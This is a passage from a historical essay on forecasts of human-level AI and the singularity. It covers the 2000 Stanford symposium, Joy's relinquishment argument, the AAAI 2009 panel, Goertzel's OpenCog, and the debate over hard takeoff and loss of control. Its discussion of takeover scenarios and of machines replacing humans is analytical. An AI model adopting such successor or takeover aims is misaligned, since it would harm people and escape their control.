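The claims became much stronger in June 2026, when Rao (2026) reported in *AI has passed the Turing test* that two language models had passed. *AI passed the Turing test. The unsettling part is how* (Popular AI, 2026) describes the experiments, by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen. In five-minute games, judges talked to one person and one machine at the same time. They chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was told to act like an introverted young person who used slang, but 36% without that persona. In fifteen-minute games with a persona, they chose GPT-5 59% of the time.

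Fifteen minutes shared between two partners is still much shorter than two hours with each. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, 2025) set no time limit, and only one participant mistook the computer for a person. That experiment used the older GPT-4, so it provides little evidence of what the models of late 2026 could do in a long interview.

The bet was still open in late 2026. Barnett (2020) posted the question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* on the forecasting site Metaculus, and by 2025 the 525 forecasters who answered had put Kurzweil's chance of winning at 85%. Winning would not settle his larger claim that AI will be able to do everything any human can by 2029, because the test covers only typed conversation, while the claim includes physical work. AI researchers have largely stopped using the test as a formal benchmark, according to *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026)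 from CHIA, a research centre at Cambridge.

In September 2026, Kurzweil still predicted human-level AI by 2029, according to ma.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* (2026). A month later, the economist John Quiggin reposted his 2005 review of Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* as *The Singularity has been postponed* (2026). Its subtitle compares superhuman AI to fusion power, as something that is always twenty years away. The comparison is unfair to Kurzweil, who has not moved his date. The singularity was forty years away when he published the book, and a *Popular Mechanics* article by Darren Orf (2026) put it nineteen years away.

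## The 2000 Stanford symposium and what peers made of the singularity, to 2009

In 1999 Kurzweil and Moravec both had new books predicting that machines would overtake people within decades. Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist at Indiana University, had won a Pulitzer Prize for *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, a book about minds and self-reference. He wanted other experts to respond to these predictions in public, so on 1 April 2000 he held a symposium at Stanford University titled "Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?"

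Hofstadter's announcement, part of which appears in Foresight Institute's *Controversial "Spiritual Robots" Debate now Online*, called the two authors "distinguished computer scientists". It added that they were not crackpots and that leading newspapers had often reviewed them favourably, though their scenarios were shocking and read like science fiction. Stanford's departments of computer science and philosophy sponsored the event. So did its Symbolic Systems Program, the Center for the Study of Language and Information, the Center for Computer-Assisted Research in the Humanities, Channel 51 and the business school's futurist club. An overflow crowd of 700 to 800 people came, according to an eyewitness report, The Integrity Papers' *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?*

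### Who spoke and who was missing

Kurzweil, Moravec, Bill Joy and John Holland were the main speakers. Joy was co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Holland, a professor at the University of Michigan, had invented genetic algorithms, the method de Garis used to make his stick legs walk. Four others gave shorter talks:

- Ralph Merkle, a nanotechnology researcher who had written about uploading for *Extropy*
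- Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired*
- Frank Drake, a radio astronomer and head of the SETI Institute, which searches for signals from other civilisations
- John Koza, who had invented genetic programming, a way of evolving whole computer programs

Hofstadter admitted to the audience that he had stacked the panel. He had invited nobody who believed that intelligence requires a biological brain, because he wanted to discuss how people should deal with intelligent machines, not whether they could exist. This kept the discussion focused, but it means the symposium can't be used to estimate how many scientists thought such machines were possible. Searle and Penrose, who had both attacked the idea in print, were not on the panel.

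The selection also favoured enthusiasts. Foresight Institute praised the event as the best academic debate on machine intelligence in years, but Drexler had founded the institute to prepare society for nanotechnology, and Merkle was affiliated with it. Holland and Koza provide the best evidence of what peers thought. Both had spent their careers on machine learning and accepted the premise, but doubted that human-level machines would come soon.

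### Holland and Koza on the timetable

Kurzweil based his argument on the accelerating growth of computing power, and said that something like Moore's law applied to software too. When Holland asked about this, Kurzweil mentioned only better development tools. Such tools help programmers write code faster, but do not show them how to make a machine intelligent.

Holland thought researchers understood little about intelligence and would not get far without much better theory. He compared the problem to fusion power, which would be extremely useful and on which governments had spent billions over five decades. In his view, progress had been poor because the theory was not good enough. McCarthy had made a similar objection to Moravec in 1976. Later events partly contradicted Holland, because companies built large language models by training bigger networks on more text, without first developing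 a good theory of intelligence.

Koza's doubt was about how much computation learning would take. He had repeatedly used genetic programming to reproduce a tiny piece of human perception or thought, equivalent to perhaps one second of brain activity. Each attempt took about 10<sup>15</sup> operations, or months on an ordinary computer. If every second of a twenty-year upbringing took that many operations to learn, a machine would need about 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> in total, which would have taken the fastest supercomputer of 2000 thousands of years.

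Kurzweil replied that a program needs to learn a skill only once, after which anyone can copy it. This was a good answer, and it describes how AI companies now work. They train a single large model, using more computation than Koza's total, and then run many copies. But the first copy still has to be trained, so Koza was right that human-level machines would have to wait for far more computing power.

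A questioner asked whether people who knew how to build a machine mind could run it on the computers of 2000. Kurzweil and Moravec both seemed to think those computers lacked the memory and speed. Too little memory could prevent the mind from running, but too little speed would only make it slow, as McCarthy had pointed out.

In his own talk, Moravec described how limited robots still were. Research robots that used flat maps could run along corridors for about a day before they got lost or stuck. He expected three-dimensional maps to extend this to months, which would be good enough for a product. Companies had tried to sell robotic cleaning machines in the 1980s, but a specialist had to program every route, and it was cheaper to pay someone the minimum wage to push a machine around. The computers that could build the new maps ran at a billion instructions per second, which he equated with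 the brain of a guppy. He then predicted human-level robots within thirty or forty years.

### "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us"

In *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an essay in the April issue of *Wired*, Joy (2000) accepted that the machines were probably coming and did not dispute the timetable, but he argued that people should consider not building them.

Joy dated his alarm to the autumn of 1998, when he sat with Searle in a hotel bar after a technology conference. Kurzweil joined them and argued that people would become robots or merge with them, and Searle answered that robots could not be conscious. Joy had always thought of sentient robots as science fiction, but he took the idea seriously from an inventor he respected. Kurzweil gave him part of *The Age of Spiritual Machines* before it came out, and Joy felt sure it understated the danger.

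The passage that troubled Joy most describes people handing over more and more decisions to machines because machines make better ones. Eventually society becomes too complex for humans to run, and switching the machines off "would amount to suicide". Kurzweil reveals only on the next page that he is quoting Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people and gravely injured Joy's friend, the computer scientist David Gelernter. Joy called Kaczynski criminally insane but saw some merit in the reasoning. *Life* had already printed much the same argument in 1970.

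Joy found more material in Moravec's *Robot*, where Moravec wrote that northern mammals wiped out almost all of South America's marsupials within a few thousand years of a land bridge joining the Americas. He argued that robots in a completely free market would do the same to humans by bidding up the price of matter, energy and space until people could not afford to live, unless taxes on the robot industries supported them. Joy was also unpersuaded by the comparison of robots to offspring, and wrote that they "would in no sense be our children".

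Kelly's Stanford talk contained an answer to the marsupial example. In his text of the talk on The Technium, *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?*, he argued that replacement is rare in nature. New species mostly fit in among old ones, and most extinctions have other causes, such as changes in climate. He expected machine minds to occupy many niches of their own, just as calculators are far better than people at arithmetic without threatening anyone. But humans have driven many species to extinction by taking over their land, and a robot industry that needed the same energy and materials as people would not be in a separate niche.

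Joy's main argument was that robots, engineered organisms and microscopic machines could copy themselves, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and large facilities, but the new technologies might need only knowledge, which would put mass destruction within reach of small groups. He expected computers to become a million times as powerful by 2030, which is what doubling every eighteen months for thirty years would produce. He had spent his career struggling to make software reliable, and he doubted that people would design something so much more powerful without mistakes.

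He proposed relinquishment, in which people would stop developing the most dangerous technologies and pursuing some kinds of knowledge. He rejected Drexler's proposal for a defensive shield of tiny machines because the shield might itself attack living things. As precedents, he cited the United States' unilateral decision to give up biological weapons and the 1972 and 1993 treaties banning biological and chemical weapons. He admitted that checking compliance would be harder for technologies with commercial uses. Inspectors would need access to companies and computer networks on an unprecedented scale, and scientists would need to report colleagues who broke the rules.

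The 1972 treaty is a weaker precedent than Joy suggested. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme, and the treaty has no inspection system that might have caught the violation. Joy also did not specify which research should stop, so it is hard to judge what society would have given up under his proposal.

### The reaction to Joy

At the symposium, Koza gave Joy some support, but Merkle and Moravec opposed him. Merkle warned that if responsible people held back, someone with a different view of the world might get there first. As a safeguard, he proposed sending tiny machines their copying instructions from outside, an approach Kurzweil also favoured. It would work only if nobody else could send the machines instructions. When Joy asked whether nanotechnology was mainly offensive or defensive, Merkle avoided the question, according to The Integrity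 Papers.

Moravec expected society to develop defences much as animals evolved immune systems. He argued that an engineered disease might do considerable damage if someone released it, but that a thousand times as many people would then work on stopping it as had worked on creating it. He also suggested that people could escape biological threats by ceasing to be biological. He put the chance of halting the technologies at "essentially zero", citing the same competitive pressure as in his earlier work.

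In his essay, Joy had written that he would be morally obliged to stop work if he came to believe that better software made the world more dangerous. Kurzweil made fun of this at Stanford by reading a fake press release in which Joy gave up all software and hardware development. The audience laughed. About half an hour later, Kurzweil conceded that going ahead with everything would probably be naive.

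Joy's reputation brought the subject to people who would not have read Moravec. The journalist Andrew Smith went to Silicon Valley to find out whether experts agreed with Joy. In *Alas, mankind, we knew him …* (Smith, 2001), Moravec says cheerfully that Joy had accepted the possibility of such machines and then "panicked". Justin Rattner, who directed microprocessor research at Intel, joked that Joy must have seen *The Matrix* too many times. But Rattner also told Smith that he could foresee the day when engineers could build machines smarter than people. He objected that technology does not advance smoothly and that society resists it.

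### Hofstadter's own view

Hofstadter took the two books seriously enough to organise the symposium, but he did not accept their timetable. In 2008 he said that a singularity might happen someday but probably not in the next couple of centuries, because life and intelligence were far more complex than its supporters seemed to believe. In 2023 he said he had changed his mind about this estimate.

Apart from doubting the date, Hofstadter disliked the predicted outcome. In an interview that year, quoted in Slashdot's *Douglas Hofstadter Looks At the Future*, he said that if Kurzweil's ideas came to pass it would "spell the end of human life". He preferred a world in which computers were "still very very stupid". He therefore agreed with Moravec that the machines would displace people if they came, but unlike Moravec he did not welcome this.

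### The *IEEE Spectrum* issue of 2008

Hofstadter gave his estimate to *IEEE Spectrum*, the magazine of the world's largest engineering society, which devoted much of its June 2008 issue to the singularity. In his introduction to the issue, *Waiting for the Rapture*, the editor Glenn Zorpette wrote that most of the invited authors had no public record of either embracing or rejecting the idea. His own opinion was that "the emperor isn't wearing anything, for heaven's sake."

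Zorpette called the brain a very powerful and very odd computer and thought it only a matter of time before a machine was conscious. He objected, however, to the predicted dates, which he found suspiciously convenient for middle-aged people who hoped to live forever. This is a reasonable suspicion about Kurzweil's plans for his own body. But it doesn't explain why Vinge, who feared the singularity, expected it even sooner, and a convenient forecast can still be correct.

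The magazine also asked ten well-known people for their opinions. Andy Ross's abridged text of the issue includes their replies:

| Respondent | Background | View in 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| John Casti | Modeller of complex systems | Scientifically sound; only the timing is in doubt |
| Jim Fruchterman | Engineer and social entrepreneur | Plausible as a major shift in the rate of change |
| Gordon Bell | Computer designer at Microsoft | Broadly supports it, but cannot see the steps |
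| Eric Hahn | Software entrepreneur | An exciting problem, but improving human health and education matters more |
| Esther Dyson | Technology investor | More interested in a singularity that comes from biology |
| Douglas Hofstadter | Cognitive scientist | Possible, but probably not for centuries |
| Jeff Hawkins | Founder of Palm and Numenta | Smarter machines, but never runaway growth |
| Gordon Moore | Co-founder of Intel | Unlikely, at least for a long time |
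| Steven Pinker | Psychologist at Harvard | No reason at all to believe in it |
| T. J. Rodgers | Head of a chip company | Does not believe in it |

According to a blog on biology in science fiction, only Casti, Hahn and Fruchterman expected a singularity within 70 years. The magazine chose the ten for their prominence, and few of them did AI research, so their views are a sample of opinion among technology leaders, not a survey of the field.

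Moore was sceptical of the singularity, even though its forecasters relied heavily on the law named after him. He admitted that he didn't know why he doubted it, but pointed out that human evolution had produced much more than intellect, including hands. Pinker said that futurists had also vividly imagined domed cities and jet packs, and that processing power was not "pixie dust".

Hawkins made the most precise objection to Good's argument. He expected machines to become more intelligent than people, perhaps quite soon, but he thought intelligence came largely from training and experience, which take time however fast the hardware is. He added that exponential growth consumes resources exponentially and must run into limits. Unlike people, machines can share what they have learned by copying it, so training would slow them down less. His point about resources is sound, but it doesn't establish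 how far machines would get before reaching those limits.

Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher and historian of science in Darmstadt, denied that progress was accelerating at all. In *Singular Simplicity* (2008), he compared his own life with his grandmother's. Between the 1880s and the 1960s she saw the arrival of electric light, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics and computers, and child mortality in industrial countries fell by 80%. Nordmann, born in 1956, thought that only information technology had changed at such a pace in his own lifetime. This counts against Kurzweil's claim that all technology accelerates, but not against Kurzweil's narrower forecasts about computing. Nordmann accepted that computing had followed Moore's law so far.

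Nordmann's best example was communication between brains and computers. In 2002 people could send 2 bits per minute, and by 2006 they could send 40, or about five letters. Enthusiasts inferred that the method would match the speed of speech by 2020. He replied that sending each bit took great concentration, and that extrapolating the trend would not change this. In 2023 two research teams got around the problem by decoding the brain signals of paralysed women as they tried to speak, and reached 62 and 78 words per minute. That is roughly half the speed of conversation, so the enthusiasts' date was too early, but Nordmann had underestimated how far researchers could overcome the problem.

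The MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks agreed with much of Kurzweil's forecast but thought it too dramatic. He expected machines with human-level intelligence, emotions and even consciousness, though not before 2030. They would need the object recognition of a two-year-old, the language of a four-year-old, the dexterity of a six-year-old and the social understanding of an eight-year-old, which he thought might take ten years or a hundred. He did not fear a takeover, because he expected people to put the same technology into their own bodies and stay ahead of the machines. De Garis had already questioned whether someone who added enough machinery to their body would still be human.

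Vinge, whose piece came last in the issue, stood by his 1993 forecast. Asked whether computers would ever be as smart as humans, he suggested the answer "Yes, but only briefly." He had also added a fifth route to superhuman intelligence, in which the tiny processors embedded in everyday objects join into a single network.

### The AAAI panel

That same year, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, began a study of its own. Its president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, told The New York Times that sooner or later the field had to make some sort of statement (*Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man*, 2009). He thought technologists were taking over the role of religion, with ideas that resembled the Rapture, the Christian belief that the faithful will be carried up to heaven.

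Horvitz led the study with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, including Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun, the philosopher Margaret Boden and David Waltz, whose forecast from hardware trends Muehlhauser later collected. The panel did not include Minsky, Moravec, Kurzweil or Vinge, and so left out the best-known people who thought machine intelligence imminent. For the 2000 symposium, Hofstadter had instead left out people who thought it impossible.

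The members split into three groups, which considered long-term fears about control, shorter-term problems, and ethical and legal questions. After several months of emails and telephone calls, they met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had met in 1975 to agree on safety rules for genetic engineering. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, stressed that the two situations were quite different. The biologists had paused some experiments because their field was moving so fast, while AI researchers openly said they found their progress somewhat disappointing.

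Horvitz and Selman reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control. They published no vote, probabilities or dates, so readers cannot tell how many members dissented or how unlikely the rest thought these outcomes were. They also gave few reasons. AI's slow progress was a reason to expect a long wait, but it did not show what would happen once machines could design better machines.

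The panel still recommended research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex computer systems, to reduce surprises. Some members also wanted researchers to define an intelligence explosion more clearly, distinguish its possible forms and study how likely and how risky each one was. Another recommendation was that scientists should tell the public that radical outcomes were unlikely, but the panel had little basis for this reassurance if nobody had yet properly defined an intelligence explosion.

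The other two groups dealt with nearer-term problems. They recommended work on protecting privacy, building machines that could explain their reasoning and uncertainty, and handing control smoothly between machines and people. They asked who would be liable when an autonomous system made a serious mistake, and what would happen to people who lived with machines that only appeared to care about them. They also wanted research on criminal uses of AI to start before there was any evidence of them. The New York Times gave the example of a speech synthesiser that could pass for human, and fraudsters have since used cloned voices to pass for real people.

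The newspaper's headline nearly reversed the panel's view on superintelligence. However, Tom Mitchell, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon, told the paper that he had arrived believing Joy and Kurzweil were far off in their predictions, and that the meeting had made him want to speak out more, especially about the vast amounts of personal data that companies collected.

In a later talk, *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled that the members had wanted careful study but saw no great urgency. He said the warnings had come from outside AI and seemed too alarmist. Minsky had written about the same danger from inside the field in 1984, though Selman may have been right about the warnings the members were hearing in 2009. Selman added that within five years a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds.

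In 2014 Horvitz started a study at Stanford that is meant to report on AI's effects for a century. *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) traces it to the AAAI panel. Others remembered the panel mainly for its doubts. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021), a survey that likens some dismissals of AI risk to climate change denial, quotes the panel's conclusion at length as an example of scepticism. The quotation stops just before Horvitz and Selman call for more research on preventing unexpected behaviour.

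## Ben Goertzel and the artificial general intelligence community, 1997 to 2026

In 2009, when AAAI's panel reported its scepticism about a coming singularity, a much smaller group of researchers was already holding an annual conference on building machines with general intelligence. Ben Goertzel, the conference's main organiser, was an AI researcher and a committed transhumanist. From 1998 to 2001, his company Webmind had 45 people working on building such machines.

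### Who coined the term

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, which Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland wrote for a 1997 conference of Drexler's Foresight Institute as a warning about war. Gubrud (1997) used the term for AI systems, conscious or not, that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can replace human intelligence in almost any industrial or military operation.

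Gubrud thought such machines would remove a human limit on arms races, because people get tired, make mistakes and resist fighting senseless wars. Combined with nanotechnology, the machines could run weapons factories that copied themselves, perhaps every fifteen minutes. A country that started an hour after its rival would be four doublings behind, with a sixteenth as many factories, so each side would want to start first. Gubrud cited Moravec on computing power and Vinge on the singularity. Both thought competition made the machines unstoppable, but Gubrud called for arms control and a single international security system.

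Goertzel did not know about this paper when he adopted the same term. He recalls in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book provisionally titled "Real AI", which he thought too controversial. He asked friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, a former employee, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Kurzweil's term, "strong AI", implied that existing programs were weak, although Deep Blue was very strong at chess. Philosophers also used it for Searle's question of whether a machine that behaves as if it has a mind actually has one. The new term echoed "general intelligence", which psychologists try to measure with IQ tests. Goertzel admits that "general" is not quite right either, since any real system will be better at some problems than others.

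The book, which came out in 2007 according to IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*, defined AGI partly by self-understanding and autonomous self-control. Current definitions are often closer to Gubrud's. For example, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 report for RAND by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, defines AGI as systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people.

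### A workshop, a conference and a journal

Goertzel and his colleagues held a workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, in 2006 and the first full conference at the University of Memphis in March 2008. The *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* followed in 2009. The term appealed to computer scientists who were frustrated by their field's narrow focus, according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*

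Several people and organisations behind the field had strong transhumanist ties. Goertzel chaired Humanity+, formerly the World Transhumanist Association. Kurzweil sponsored a prize for the best conference paper, and de Garis presented his forecast of an artilect war at the 2008 meeting. Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford hosted the 2012 conference.

Others had no known role in the movement. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University who had worked at Webmind, helped start the conference and was the journal's first editor. Stan Franklin, who built computer models of human cognition, hosted the Memphis meeting. Peter Norvig spoke at the 2011 conference, which was held at Google.

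Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, provide some evidence of how the community differed from the rest of AI. They sent the same questions to the 111 people at the Oxford meetings and to 100 of the most cited AI authors, and received 72 and 29 replies respectively.

| | AGI conference | Most cited authors |
|---|---|---|
| Median year for a 50% chance that machines can do most human jobs | 2040 | 2050 |
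| Thought brain emulation might contribute most | 46% | 0% |
| Median chance that superintelligence follows within 30 years | 90% | 50% |
| Average chance of an extremely good outcome | 28% | 20% |
| Average chance of an existential catastrophe | 24% | 8% |

The two groups gave fairly similar dates but differed sharply about brain emulation, the technique behind Moravec's and Hanson's uploads. This is a sign of shared roots, though a researcher can study emulation without wanting to be uploaded. The conference participants were also more worried than the cited authors, so people interested in building AGI were not necessarily confident that it would go well. Most of the participants did technical work, but the meetings included a conference on AI's risks, which may have attracted people who were already concerned.

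### OpenCog and Hyperon

Goertzel's main technical project was OpenCog, an open-source system that began in 2008 with software from his company Novamente. Its programs share a memory called the AtomSpace, a network of concepts and the relations between them. A relation can join several concepts or other relations. Each relation is stored with numbers that indicate how likely it is to be true and how much evidence supports it.

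One of the programs does probabilistic reasoning. Another searches for programs that explain what the system has observed, preferring short ones because simple explanations are more likely to hold in new cases. Goertzel expected the methods to help one another, so that when the reasoning program got stuck, the search might find a pattern it could use.

For example, a robot playing with blocks might use this reasoning to estimate how often a red block will make a stable base. It would start from four known figures: 90% of red blocks are heavy, 80% of heavy blocks make a stable base, 20% of all blocks are heavy, and 30% of all blocks make a stable base.

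1. Blocks that are both heavy and stable make up 0.20 × 0.80 = 16% of the total.
2. This leaves 14% that are stable but light. Light blocks are 80% of the total, so 0.14 ÷ 0.80 = 17.5% of them are stable.
3. A red block is therefore stable with probability 0.90 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.175, or about 74%.

The robot can estimate this without having built on a red block. But the calculation assumes that colour is unrelated to stability once the weight is known, and a system that chains many such steps can accumulate large errors.

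In *What Would It Take to Move Rapidly Toward Beneficial Human-Level AGI?* (October 2010), Goertzel asked for 33 people and $25 million over five years. He expected this to produce an "AGI toddler" that could respond sensibly to the instruction "Build me something surprising out of blocks." He estimated that his team had implemented about 40% of the design, but admitted that 40% of a brain does not provide 40% of a brain's function. Several unsolved problems remained, each big enough for a doctoral thesis.

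OpenCog was therefore serious research, but its forecast was speculative. Its components used established ideas from logic, probability and computer science, but nobody had shown that combining them would produce a mind. Goertzel blamed slow progress mainly on a lack of money. In 2017 he founded SingularityNET, a blockchain-based marketplace for AI services, which raised about $36 million by selling digital tokens. That was more than he had asked for in 2010, though OpenCog was only one of SingularityNET's projects, and no AI with a toddler's abilities appeared within five years.

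In the early 2020s, Goertzel's team began replacing OpenCog with Hyperon, which can spread its memory across many computers. Its programming language, MeTTa, stores programs in the same network as knowledge, so a program can inspect and rewrite its own code. Hyperon can also work with neural networks, including large language models.

### Cosmism

Alongside the software, Goertzel developed a philosophy that he set out in *A Cosmist Manifesto* (2010). In it, he looks forward to people merging with technology, uploading their minds and spreading through space, and combines these hopes with ideas about personal growth and consciousness. In a talk that November, he said that human minds tie themselves in "knots" of fear and self-contradiction, and that science and spiritual practice together might loosen them.

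The name recalls de Garis's Cosmists, but Goertzel did not consider human extinction an acceptable sacrifice. He hoped to become a "transhuman superbeing" himself and wanted others to be free to remain human. He also suspected that precognition and extrasensory perception were real, and defended a psychologist's experiments on precognition against statistical criticism. Most scientists would consider this a serious lapse of judgement, but the block calculation does not depend on these views. His philosophy did affect his arguments about the dangers of AGI.

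### The "Scary Idea"

The Singularity Institute had helped pay for OpenCog's launch, and Goertzel had taken the title of director of research at the institute. By his own account, he never directed any of its research except OpenCog. The institute later dropped the project, and he gave up the title but remained an adviser.

When Goertzel wrote about his plans in 2010, readers influenced by the institute filled the comments with warnings. One told him that continuing without complete certainty of safety amounted to "committing the Holocaust". Goertzel replied in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea*, which he defined as the claim that anyone who builds advanced AGI without a provably safe design will very probably end the human race. He said he could not find a clear argument for it, so he reconstructed one from what he had heard and read:

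1. A mind chosen at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to people.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so a machine with only roughly human values could soon lose all respect for them.
3. Once a machine is intelligent enough, a hard takeoff is fairly likely, and people would have little hope of stopping it.
4. Unless the machine's design is provably friendly, a hard takeoff will probably produce something that does not respect people's right to exist.

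Goertzel agreed that the conclusion made sense if these premises were true. He found the claim about random minds plausible, although he thought great intelligence might bring empathy with it. But he saw no good argument for the rest. Human values had changed through history and taken many forms, which suggested to him that they were robust. Defenders of the institute answered that the hard part is getting the values into a machine at all. Their argument is stronger, because the people who held those different values all had human brains, and a machine would not.

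Goertzel expected machines to reach human intelligence gradually, leaving time to study them. He proposed building artificial toddlers, household robots and scientists' assistants, observing how they behaved, and developing a theory of machine ethics from the results. Humanity could then decide whether to continue, pause or build an "AGI Nanny" to watch over other dangerous technology. He did not explain how humanity would pause, and wrote in the same essay that it would never voluntarily halt technological progress.

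He also doubted that anyone could prove a machine safe. A proof would rest on current physics, which scientists might revise, and would need a precise mathematical definition of friendliness, which nobody had. These are strong reasons not to wait for a proof, but they are not evidence that an unproven machine would be safe.

Goertzel insisted that proving something possible does not prove it likely. But even an unlikely danger can justify a delay. If a hard takeoff had a 20% chance of happening and a 50% chance of causing extinction if it did, the risk of extinction would be 10%.

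He answered that delay would also lead to deaths, because AGI could cure diseases. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.7% of everyone alive. Even if AGI could prevent all of those deaths, a year's delay would prevent more deaths among people now living than it caused if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than 0.7 percentage points. So the disagreement is partly about whether a year of theoretical work would reduce the risk by that much. Goertzel thought researchers would learn little without early systems to study.

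The institute's side is clearest in Muehlhauser and Goertzel (2012), *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*. Muehlhauser, by then the institute's executive director, began with beliefs they shared, including that involuntary death is bad and avoidable and that people can improve themselves by merging with technology. He agreed that the institute should have published a formal argument years earlier, and he offered a new paper he had co-written, which argued that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion could destroy everything people value. Goertzel agreed with most of it but pointed out that it did not defend the Scary Idea.

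Muehlhauser and Goertzel disagreed more deeply about whether a very intelligent machine could have a stupid goal, such as turning every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. Muehlhauser thought such a machine would be unlikely to change its goal, since it would judge the change only by the number of Mickey Mouses that resulted. Goertzel replied that no real mind is driven entirely by explicit goals, and that an intelligent system would probably drift away from one so "out of sync with the Cosmos". He conceded that he had no rigorous argument for this.

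The reply also creates a problem for Goertzel. If experience can change a machine's goals, it can change good ones as well as silly ones, which is close to the fear that human values would not last. He needs machines to drift towards goals that are good for people, and only his Cosmist belief in a harmony between intelligence and the universe suggests that they would.

In 2010 Goertzel counted Bostrom among the well-informed futurists who did not accept the Scary Idea. But in the article *Superintelligence*, Goertzel (2015) argued against both Bostrom's book about the dangers of AI and Yudkowsky's writings. The article appeared in the journal that had begun with Moravec's paper in 1998.

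### Shane Legg, DeepMind and the Singularity Summits

After Webmind, Legg studied in Switzerland under Marcus Hutter, a theorist of machine intelligence. His doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), includes a mathematical definition of intelligence that he and Hutter had developed:

intelligence = the sum, over all environments, of 2<sup>−K</sup> × V

Here an environment is any world or game that a computer could simulate. V is the machine's expected reward in that environment, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Simpler environments count for more. One that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one millionth. A machine must succeed in many environments to score well, so a program that can only play chess scores badly. No computer can calculate the score exactly, because no general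 method can find the shortest description of every environment.

Legg's thesis was respectable computer science, and it won a $10,000 prize from the Singularity Institute's Canadian branch. In a 2011 interview with Kruel, he called AI his number one risk for the century.

In 2010 Legg founded DeepMind in London with Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former chess prodigy, and Mustafa Suleyman. They looked for backers at the Singularity Summit, a public conference that the Singularity Institute had run since 2006. Speakers at the first summit, at Stanford, included Kurzweil, Bostrom and Yudkowsky, but also Hofstadter and the environmentalist Bill McKibben, a critic of human enhancement. Goertzel praised the institute for inviting people who disagreed with it. The philosopher David Chalmers spoke in 2009 and turned his talk into a paper on the singularity. The *Journal of Consciousness Studies*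 issue on the singularity includes replies from Hutter and the philosopher Daniel Dennett, as well as a paper by Goertzel on the AI nanny.

In August 2010 Hassabis spoke at the summit in San Francisco. According to an account published by SPE, a society of petroleum engineers, he stalled before saying "AGI" aloud. Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis and Legg to Peter Thiel, an investor who helped fund the institute and the summits, and Thiel became one of DeepMind's first backers.

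The singularity movement therefore gave DeepMind an audience and early money. DeepMind took its methods mainly from machine learning and neuroscience and did not use OpenCog's design. In 2013 it showed that one learning method could master several Atari video games from the images on the screen, a small step towards the range of abilities in Legg's definition of intelligence. Google bought the company in January 2014.

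### AGI becomes a company goal

OpenAI, founded in 2015, also made AGI its aim. Its 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) credits the company with bringing AGI into the mainstream, and argues that promises about a vague, distant future attract investment because nobody can check them. This criticism is fair when applied to claims that AGI will transform civilisation, but less so when applied to claims about current models, which outsiders can test.

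The vagueness of the term "AGI" became harder to ignore as AI models improved. In 2023 Microsoft researchers published a paper claiming to see "sparks" of AGI in OpenAI's GPT-4, but OpenAI's executives dismissed the claim, according to EBSCO. In March 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that some computer scientists still avoided the term because they thought it impossible to define or measure. That month Legg and his colleagues at Google DeepMind published a proposal for measuring progress towards AGI.

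Goertzel's own projects remained much smaller. He was chief scientist of Hanson Robotics, which built the humanoid robot Sophia, for a time. In 2024 SingularityNET joined other blockchain companies in the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance, and in 2025 it was still developing Hyperon. The eighteenth AGI conference took place in Reykjavik that August. Goertzel also appeared on the podcast of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against dangerous AI. In the episode, *Facing Superintelligence (with Ben Goertzel)*, he discussed the old taboos about AGI and whether anyone can make such machines share human values.

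## AI risk writers who first welcomed machine successors, 1996 to 2014

Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose warnings Goertzel criticised in 2010, spent the late 1990s trying to bring about a superintelligence as soon as he could, and was willing to let it decide whether humanity should survive. Nick Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association and later brought similar warnings into universities. By 2014 both men thought machine successors would be a disaster unless people first learned to control the machines' goals.

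### "As fast as possible"

Yudkowsky left high school to teach himself. He read in a library copy of a book by Vinge that the world would pass beyond human understanding once people created intelligences greater than their own, and decided at once to spend his life on the singularity. In November 1996, aged 17, he announced his essay "Staring into the Singularity" on the Extropians' mailing list. The announcement, *Sites* (Yudkowsky, 1996), includes his interim meaning of life: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

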